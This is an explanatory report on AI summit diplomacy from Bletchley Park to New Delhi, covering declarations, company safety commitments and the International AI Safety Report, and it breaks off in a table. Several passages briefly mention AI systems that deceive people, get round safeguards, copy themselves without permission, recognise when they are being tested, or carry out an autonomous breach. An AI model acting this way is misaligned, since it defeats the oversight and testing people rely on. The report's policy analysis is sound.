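# International consensus on AI trust, safety and access, and the likely disputes at AI summits

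## What governments mean by consensus, trust, safety and access

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments use the summits to issue joint declarations, and at some they have also collected promises from AI companies. Governments now also work on AI in other forums. The United Nations has opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to all 193 member states. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has included the heads of AI companies in its leaders' talks. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

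The G7, the UN and China all held meetings on AI within roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The next summit in the series will have the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

| Meeting | Dates | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
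| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India as co-chair |
| AI Impact Summit | 19–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India |
| G7 summit | 15–17 June 2026 | Évian-les-Bains | France |
| Second Pax Silica summit | 25–26 June 2026 | Washington | United States |
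| UN Global Dialogue, first session | 6–7 July 2026 | Geneva | United Nations |
| World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting | 17–20 July 2026 | Shanghai | China |
| UN Global Dialogue, second session | May 2027 | New York | United Nations |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland |

The United States and China also held their own talks in 2026, and that autumn there were several calls for international control of the most capable AI systems.

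### How governments write a summit declaration

The summit series has no charter, no fixed membership and no permanent staff. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo for officials who plan the meetings, the host chooses whom to invite and sets the agenda. "Sherpas", the personal representatives of heads of government, then negotiate the text. Eighteen months later, an update by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

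A declaration therefore starts as the host's draft, and there is little time to change it. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on a British draft for Bletchley dated 16 October 2023. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before ministers met, while the European Commission pressed for an approach in line with the EU's AI legislation. The EU's member governments had three days, from 27 to 30 October, to approve the result, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023).

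By the time leaders arrive at a summit, the list of signatories may be the main thing still undecided. Three days before the Paris summit, EU officials sent member governments the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) with its wording in place but the number of signatories blank in its opening line, "Participants from XX countries". In New Delhi, the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, delayed the declaration by a day to gather more signatures. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he told reporters, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), but he would not describe what the governments were signing. A government that dislikes the text at this stage can do little except decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris.

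Endorsing a summit text creates no legal duty. The EU approved the Seoul texts of May 2024, like those of the other summits, as a "non-binding instrument". No parliament has to ratify such a text and no court can enforce it. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues argue that regular meetings still put pressure on those who make promises. For example, at Seoul, governments got companies to agree to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. But their memo came out before the Paris summit, and people who had organised earlier summits helped inform it, so it may be too confident in the format.

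### Resolutions and treaties

A UN General Assembly resolution also begins as a draft by one government, its sponsor, but the procedure then differs. Every member state has a seat, and the sponsor cannot exclude any of them. The UN secretariat translates the draft into six languages, and delegations normally receive it at least a day before they decide. They can adopt it with or without a vote.

In diplomacy, consensus means that a text is adopted without a vote and no delegation has formally objected. The United Nations' guide *Action Phase* explains that a government with considerable objections may still join a consensus because the great majority wants the text, even if it would find it hard to vote "yes". American Model United Nations' *Consensus Building at the United Nations* reports that 247 of 330 resolutions in the General Assembly's 71st session were adopted this way.

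The rule gives every delegation some leverage, since one formal objection blocks consensus and sponsors will often soften a text to avoid one. But if a holdout asks for too much, the others can call a vote, win it, and drop their concessions. A summit host can't threaten a vote, so it can either weaken the text until the reluctant government signs or publish it without that government's name.

A recorded vote also provides better evidence than a list of endorsements, because it shows who voted against and who abstained. However, an Assembly resolution has similar legal force to a summit declaration because it is a recommendation, as the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains.

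A treaty binds the states that consent to it. Consent takes several steps, and a government can stop at any of them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a treaty on AI. Its ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September, and the EU signed that day based on a separate decision of 28 August, according to the European Commission (2025). A signature alone usually signals an intention to join. The obligations begin once a state has ratified the treaty, or completed its own equivalent step, and enough others have done the same.

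Agreeing on a treaty's wording is separate from accepting its duties, as the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 shows. The negotiating conference could adopt the text only by consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. Some delegations argued that an overwhelming majority amounted to consensus anyway. Days later the General Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, as *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts. Its adoption did not bind the three objectors. There is no comprehensive multilateral treaty on AI safety for governments to join or refuse.

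### Nominal and substantive consensus

None of these legal forms shows how far governments agree. Distinguishing nominal from substantive consensus is more useful for that. A *nominal consensus* exists when many governments endorse one text, whether or not it commits them to anything. A *substantive consensus* exists when governments accept the same obligations, understand them in the same way, and act on them.

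Take an invented clause on incident reporting, which means telling an authority, another government or the public about a serious AI failure or misuse. A weak form might read:

> We recognise the importance of sharing information about serious AI incidents, on a voluntary basis and in line with national circumstances.

And a strong one:

> Each participant will notify the others within 72 hours of learning that an AI system has caused a death or shut down a hospital, power or water service, and will open its incident records to a joint review team once a year.

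A government could endorse the weak clause and report nothing for ten years without breaking a promise. Under the strong clause, the same failure to report would be a breach, and the review team might discover it. Diplomats call this kind of mutual checking *verification*. The strong clause would also be far harder to negotiate, because officials would argue about the 72 hours, whether a near miss counts, and what happens when an intelligence agency is the first to know. Governments would sign the weak clause largely because it avoids these arguments.

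Real declarations contain much of this weaker language. In the New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments "take note of" a "voluntary and non-binding" charter on spreading AI resources and "recognize" a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI, but neither verb obliges anyone to act.

Binding and non-binding agreements can both be either substantive or nominal. Negotiators can fill a treaty with promises to "endeavour" and "consider", while governments sometimes carry out a non-binding promise in full. Even a strong clause remains a nominal consensus if everyone ignores it. An agreement's verbs are the first thing to check, but only what governments do afterwards can show that it was substantive.

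### Trust in a system, trust in a government

The requirement that governments understand a text in the same way is hard to meet because the main words of AI diplomacy each have several meanings. Trust, for example, has two important meanings.

Governments use "trust" in two senses. One is the public's confidence in AI systems. At Bletchley, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the declaration in a UK government press release as the start of a global effort "to build public trust". The other is a government's confidence in a supplier or a rival. When India joined Pax Silica during the New Delhi summit, Nair (2026), in *India AI Summit*, described an emerging consensus on economic security among "allies and trusted partners".

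The two kinds of trust rest on different evidence. Members of the public judge a system by how it treats them and whether anyone answers for its mistakes. A government considering a foreign supplier wants to know whether the supplier could read its data or cut off the service on another state's orders. When it deals with a rival, it wants to know whether the rival is keeping its promises. Good test results for a model may reassure the public without helping a foreign ministry judge whether supply will continue next year. Citizens may also happily use an app that their own government bars from its offices.

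Even administrative choices can affect trust between governments. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues point out that housing a summit secretariat at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, might hinder trust because China is not a member.

### Which harms count as safety

Safety means preventing harm from AI, but governments disagree about which harms to focus on. These range from harms that already occur, such as fraud, misinformation, and biased decisions about loans or benefits, to catastrophic ones. The catastrophic harms are misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. People who worry about catastrophic harms concentrate on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

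Two civil society and research bodies, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, held discussions on AI governance on 17 February 2026, in the week of the New Delhi summit. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed on goals like transparency and the prevention of harm but could not agree on which harms to put first. One participant called this a "tyranny of small differences". Many from the Global South, and people who work directly with victims of online harm, put present harms first and worried that attention to frontier risks would obscure them. The proposed remedy was to cooperate on harms that communities already experience without waiting for a shared definition.

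This is an organisers' summary of two sessions with unnamed speakers, so it is good evidence that the disagreement exists but poor evidence of how governments divide over it. The proposed remedy of starting with present harms is also not entirely neutral, because it gives those harms priority. And the differences may not be so small. Anyone who fears loss of control will want experts to test a handful of companies' models before release, while addressing biased decisions requires measures such as courts, regulators and test data in local languages in every country where people use the systems. Governments cannot spend the same money and negotiating time on both.

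The participants also separated safety from *security*, the protection of AI systems against deliberate manipulation, but noted that the boundary is blurring. A footnote to the Paris statement makes the official meaning of safety narrower than the everyday one by confining it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that governments also kept military uses out of the UN Dialogue.

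### The layers of access

Access is a country's ability to use, adapt or build AI. It comes in layers, and a government can have one without the next.

The simplest form of access is *using* a model that someone else runs. A clinic, for example, pays for a service over the internet, while the supplier keeps the model and may withdraw it or change the price. *Adapting* a model is harder, and a local university that wants to retrain one for its own language usually needs an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anybody can download, run and alter. *Owning compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, is harder still. Most countries have to rent it because the United States and China together control about 90% of AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Diplomats use the term *capacity-building*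 for help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that any of this requires.

The last layer is *a say in the rules*. China's delegate at Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, called for two of the layers in one speech: a greater voice for developing countries and AI technologies under open-source terms, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI went further, tracing the divide between countries to their capacity to influence how AI develops, and not only to their access to the technology.

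A say in the rules is also the kind of access that designers of negotiations are most tempted to limit. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues proposed that a core group govern advanced AI, with membership based on factors such as national AI capabilities and expert talent. Their list of sixteen possible members includes the EU but no country from Africa or Latin America. They argue that a small group is more likely to reach concrete results, but accept that it would lose legitimacy. Attending a summit doesn't guarantee influence either. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* found that the New Delhi summit had given civil society groups and researchers more ways to take part, but not yet meaningful influence over decisions.

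### Where safety and access conflict

Suppose a company trains a model that could help an unskilled person break into the control systems of a power grid. If the company runs the model on its own machines, it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and fix faults as they appear. It can also limit the service to customers it has vetted, or a government can impose an *export control*, a restriction on supplying the technology to foreigners. Either restriction leaves fewer people able to misuse the model, but it also shuts out foreign hospitals, universities and the engineers who defend foreign power grids. Excluding those engineers creates a safety risk of its own, because a model that helps attackers find weaknesses can help defenders find them first.

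If the company publishes the weights, control of the model passes from the company to whoever has a copy, which creates both benefits and dangers. A ministry abroad can run the model on its own computers, keep its citizens' data in the country and adapt the model to local needs, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. But anyone else who downloads the model can run it without the company's filters, or retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the company cannot recall the copies.

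The severity of this conflict depends on the model. If a model adds little to what a search engine already offers, releasing it poses hardly any danger to weigh against the benefits. Restricting a model also does less good when a comparable one is already free to download, because the restriction barely hinders a determined attacker but still denies the excluded country access. Much of the argument between governments is about how dangerous a given model is and how long a restriction would remain effective.

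Trust between governments matters here because a country denied a model cannot easily tell whether the state withholding it is worried about danger or protecting a commercial or military lead. The excluded country may suspect the worse motive even when the danger is real, and prefer an open-weight model that has weaker safeguards but that the supplier cannot withdraw. Independent testing would help to distinguish the two cases if the excluded government had reason to believe the results.

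Some kinds of access involve no such trade-off. Tewari and Hickok write that many regions lack data in local languages, standards for evaluating AI systems, and courts and institutions able to hold anyone accountable for those systems. A country that gained these could make more use of AI and would be better able to notice when it does harm.

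## From Bletchley Park to Paris, 2023 to 2025: an agreement on risk that lost two signatures

Britain called the first AI summit to discuss the dangers of frontier models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration about those dangers on 1 November 2023. Fifteen months later, in Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that China and about sixty other governments accepted.

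### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In its best-known passage, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned that the most significant capabilities of frontier models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It named misuse and loss of control as possible causes. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They also said the models' capabilities were hard to predict because nobody fully understood them.

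The signatories agreed on much less about how to respond. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective" policies, meaning that each country would write its own. The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and a government could endorse it without changing a law or testing a model. Its most definite plans were to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024.

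The declaration also covers bias, privacy and human rights, and welcomes policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. China wanted more. Its delegate, Wu Zhaohui, called for open-source release and a larger voice for developing countries, and said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. In the declaration, the governments promised an "inclusive global dialogue" but did not mention open-source release.

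The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants held "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". They debated whether open-source models posed particular dangers or helped innovation and transparency, including research on safety techniques. Some thought that AI's effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and many wanted to tackle present harms and frontier risks at the same time. Some ranked access to data and compute among the most important conditions for safety. The summary does not link these views to countries, so it cannot show how governments divided. But Britain wanted its summit to look like a success and had no reason to exaggerate the disagreements.

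Participants left the harder proposals for later summits: turning companies' voluntary promises into law, presuming that certain models are dangerous until their developers prove otherwise, and letting governments test models early in training.

Far fewer governments joined the main practical arrangement at Bletchley than signed the declaration. On the second day, ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain. China, India and Brazil had endorsed the warning about catastrophic harm the day before but were not part of the testing plan.

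### Seoul, May 2024

The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). As its title suggests, the agenda now included economic growth and access as well as safety.

On safety, though, the ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley had been. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out, with companies and researchers, the thresholds at which such risks would be severe if nobody reduced them, and had "the ambition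 of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as a commitment by 27 nations, which is stronger than the ministers' own wording.

China did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), although Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recorded in its 2024 account of the meeting that a Chinese delegation attended the ministerial sessions. Brazil and Ireland, which had both endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the list, although the EU signed and Ireland is a member. China had accepted the word "catastrophic" six months earlier, so its absence does not show that it had stopped believing in severe risks. But from Seoul onwards, one of the two countries that build most frontier models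 had not signed the most detailed text that governments had agreed on frontier risk.

### What became of the companies' promises

Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China. Four more joined later. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight commitments. Each company would assess its frontier models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable", and explain how it meant to stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. Each company also had to publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit.

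The companies' promise not to build a model was stronger than any commitment governments had made themselves. But each company would choose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", so two companies could keep the promise while accepting quite different risks.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows that six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight that fell short. The other five were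 American, French, Korean and Emirati, so a divide between China and the West does not explain the failures.

The frameworks that did appear are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was the central promise made at Seoul.

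A young industry was bound to score badly against the standards of nuclear power, and the scores measure documents, not behaviour. But the vagueness is a problem by any standard, because if a company has said only that it "may consider" a pause, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its word.

Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The change came in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund explain the company's reasoning that if it paused while less careful rivals carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. They note that the old policy always had an escape clause, that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and that it now publishes regular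 risk reports. Williams and Freund were worried at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably not have kept.

Anthropic's argument is a problem for the whole Seoul approach, which relies on separate voluntary promises. If a promise to stop makes sense only when competitors must stop too, someone has to impose the same duty on every company.

Some of the Seoul commitments now have legal force, but only in a few jurisdictions. In the EU, as Stelling and colleagues explain, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance with the law by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. Williams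 and Freund also include New York's RAISE Act among these laws.

Companies have continued to make voluntary promises. In September 2026 six of the Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the commitment called for internal controls and independent audits but that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles after a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

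### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda further. The summit's statement is separate from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a report in HRD, a magazine for personnel managers, lists the statement's priorities. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also wanted innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on jobs, AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet", and better coordination of international governance.

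Safety was now one adjective in the statement's list of seven. In a later passage, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' commitments, and promised further work on transparency and information integrity. They did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The statement also contains none of the risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by then.

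HRD counted 64 signatories, while Climate Action, which organises sustainability events, counted 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States did not sign, for different reasons.

The best evidence of why the United States did not sign is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. The speech conflicted with much of the statement, though Vance did not go through it clause by clause. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated this as an attack on the European approach. A government with that view had little reason to endorse closer coordination of international rules.

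On inclusion, the conflict is less direct. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary of the speech, lists removing ideological bias from AI as one of four priorities. The administration was then ending diversity and inclusion programmes across the federal government, so it probably distrusted the word "inclusive" even where the Paris signatories used it to mean access for poorer countries. On sustainability, Vance stressed building power plants and chip factories, whereas the signatories wanted AI to use resources sparingly. The two sides were closest on jobs, since another of Vance's priorities was a "pro-worker" path for AI.

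Vance was also openly dismissive of safety, the main subject of the earlier summits. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". But *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic opinion piece, also recorded his remark that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

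A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States, and Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, but some critics still suspected that it wanted to please the new American administration. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security, which fits Britain's stated reason fairly well.

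Britain's complaint about national security is a little odd, because the Paris statement kept to civil uses of AI, as the earlier summits had, and Britain hosted the first of them. The British may have meant the misuse of civil AI by criminals or terrorists, which the Seoul ministers had discussed at length and the Paris signatories left out.

### A broken consensus or a thin one

Many commentators described Paris as the end of an international consensus on AI safety, and there is good evidence for this view. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, had endorsed texts on severe risk at Bletchley and Seoul, but in Paris its vice president mocked the subject and it refused to sign the declaration. The United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit, also refused. The governments that did sign accepted a text with far less about frontier risk than the one from Seoul.

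On the rival view, Paris exposed a consensus that had always been thin. The lists of signatories support it.

| Text | Governments | US | UK | China | Main content on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning of catastrophic harm |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | Plan for tests before release |
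| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | Safety as one of three linked goals |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 61 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | Praise for the earlier summits |

The Bletchley text is the only one that both the United States and China signed, and it required the least of them. It was a warning, and China did not sign when governments moved on to tests and thresholds. China signed again in Paris, but that statement contained hardly anything about frontier risk. No text from the three summits commits both countries to a specific task to reduce that risk.

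The two refusals also had little in common. Vance thought that governments worried too much about safety, while Britain wanted more in the text about security. Neither government had to say which obligations it was giving up, because a summit declaration imposed none. The American position changed mainly because voters had elected a new president in November 2024, and he could drop his predecessor's policy without legal consequences.

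Some governments acted on the early texts. Britain, the United States, Japan and others set up institutes to test AI, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This cooperation was substantive, but it involved two close allies and a few willing companies. All 28 countries agreed only that frontier models might do catastrophic harm and that governments should study the problem.

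The thin reading therefore explains more of the record, but the Paris summit still did damage. American support had made severe risk a normal subject for the summits, and a host that wanted an American signature now had a reason to leave severe risk out of the declaration. A wider group of governments endorsed another non-binding declaration in New Delhi a year later.

### What the scientists agreed

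While the governments drifted apart, the scientific work they had started at Bletchley continued. Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a report on the state of the science. An interim version came out before Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, a few weeks before Paris. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition.

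More than thirty people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then comment on a full draft. Bengio and colleagues state that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one panel member. The 29 countries included China but not the United States, although many researchers at American universities contributed to the report. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers have the final say over the text and make no policy recommendations.

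The 2026 edition contains stronger evidence for several risks that governments had named at Bletchley. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, so pre-release tests might miss dangerous capabilities.

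Bengio and colleagues were more cautious about loss of control. They concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. Their evidence predates December 2025, which makes it old for this field. By September 2026 OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argued that the incident's autonomous nature was no defence.

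The report is also relevant to access. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries that was more than half the population, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Bengio and colleagues found support for both sides of the Bletchley argument over open-weight models. These models offered large benefits to people with few resources, but their safeguards were easier to remove. The evidence alone does not settle how to weigh those benefits against the weaker safeguards.

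In April 2025, two months after Paris, a second group of more than a hundred scientists met in Singapore to try to agree on what to study next. They included people from leading American companies and from universities in China and the United States. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, 2025), which came out of the meeting, divides the research into three stages of a system's life. Work on *development* aims to make systems trustworthy from the start, for example by specifying what people want from them and checking that they comply. *Assessment* aims to measure dangerous capabilities and estimate the risk of a finished system. *Control* covers monitoring after release and ways to intervene, including shutting a system down. The stages are meant as layers of defence, so that one may catch what another misses.

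The scientists also argued that rivals might cooperate on some safety research because it helps everyone and gives little competitive advantage, just as Boeing and Airbus share information about air safety. They expected tests for dangerous capabilities and verification methods to be good candidates. The argument is plausible for shared test methods but weaker where a test reveals how a company's model works, because the knowledge that makes a model safer may also help a competitor build one.

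None of this obliged governments to do anything, partly because they had designed the process that way. They could nominate an expert without accepting the expert's conclusions, and Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. That procedure is slow and does not force anyone to cut emissions, but it makes it harder for governments to dispute the findings later.

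The scientists had also agreed on a different question from the one that divided the governments. Evidence can show that a model gives useful help to someone making a weapon, but not how much of that risk a country should accept in return for cheaper medicine or a stronger industry, or who should pay for the precautions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to harm. Vance and the European Commission could both have accepted that description and still drawn opposite conclusions.

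The report's scope made this worse in one respect. The 2026 report left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier. That avoided duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel, but it also removed several of the harms that many governments wanted to put first. The two ministers who wrote forewords described the report's purpose differently. Kanishka Narayan of Britain wrote that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and help people adopt it. Ashwini Vaishnaw of India wrote that safety for the Global South was closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to compute and data was essential.

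## New Delhi, February 2026: a declaration that almost everyone signed

A year after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, the United States and Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which India published on 21 February 2026. So did China, the rest of the G7 and all 27 EU members. The declaration also attracted more governments that were otherwise at odds than any earlier summit text had, including Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran.

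### What the governments promised

The AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted a declaration with seven thematic parts, which India called chakras, or pillars. Most open with a statement that something is important or useful and then mention one or more voluntary initiatives.

| Pillar | Initiatives attached | Operative verb |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" |
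| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying uses of AI that have worked elsewhere | "take note of" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note | "recognize the development of" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge, not yet named | "take note of the development of" |
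| Human capital | Principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on workforce development | "take note of" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for resilient and efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure | "recognize" (the principles), "take note of" (the playbook) |

None of these verbs commits a government to anything. To "take note of" a document is to acknowledge that it exists, and diplomats often choose the phrase because it implies neither approval nor rejection. "Recognize" implies slightly more approval. The strongest wording is in the last pillar, where the governments recognise that a set of principles "would guide us" towards efficient systems, but the title of those principles includes the word "voluntary".

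The more general statements are no firmer. The governments "recognize the importance" of making AI affordable for all countries, but do not say who would pay. They recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" on security, which leaves companies to act first. They also recognise that better access to research infrastructure "can promote" the use of AI in research, encourage cooperation on skills, and "underscore the importance" of saving energy. The preamble does promise that "we will work to foster shared understanding", but nobody could show that a government had broken that promise.

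Voluntary projects can still be useful. For example, a health ministry that wanted to copy another country's screening programme would benefit from a well-kept collection of such cases. But the declaration has no budget, deadline or reporting date for any of the initiatives, so governments have no agreed way to judge at the next summit whether one has worked.

AI companies made separate promises in New Delhi to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems, and to work with governments on tests in languages and cultures that existing tests neglect. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* noted that the companies kept "flexibility" over how to run those tests. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called the promises fairly mild in its *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* and saw them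 as a retreat from the companies' commitments at Seoul. The language tests have some value for safety, since a test in Hindi or Swahili may expose faults that an English one misses.

### Why the number of endorsers kept changing

News reports gave the number of endorsers as 88, 89 or 91, and some counted organisations as countries. India's first figure, on 21 February, was 88. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, explained this as 86 countries and two international organisations, though the article's headline refers to 88 countries. The two organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor rural areas.

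Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the ministry's new total of 91, made up of 89 countries and the same two organisations. The figure of 89 comes from two different counts. Global Government Forum counted 89 countries and the EU, leaving out the UN agency. The copy of the declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 89 names, including both organisations and Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

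About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so roughly a quarter of them did not endorse the declaration. South Africa, Nigeria and Thailand signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list, though this does not prove that they objected. All the countries where the leading AI developers are based endorsed the declaration.

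### How the wording changed after Paris

The Paris statement was no more binding than the New Delhi text, but the two differ greatly in what the governments were willing to mention.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
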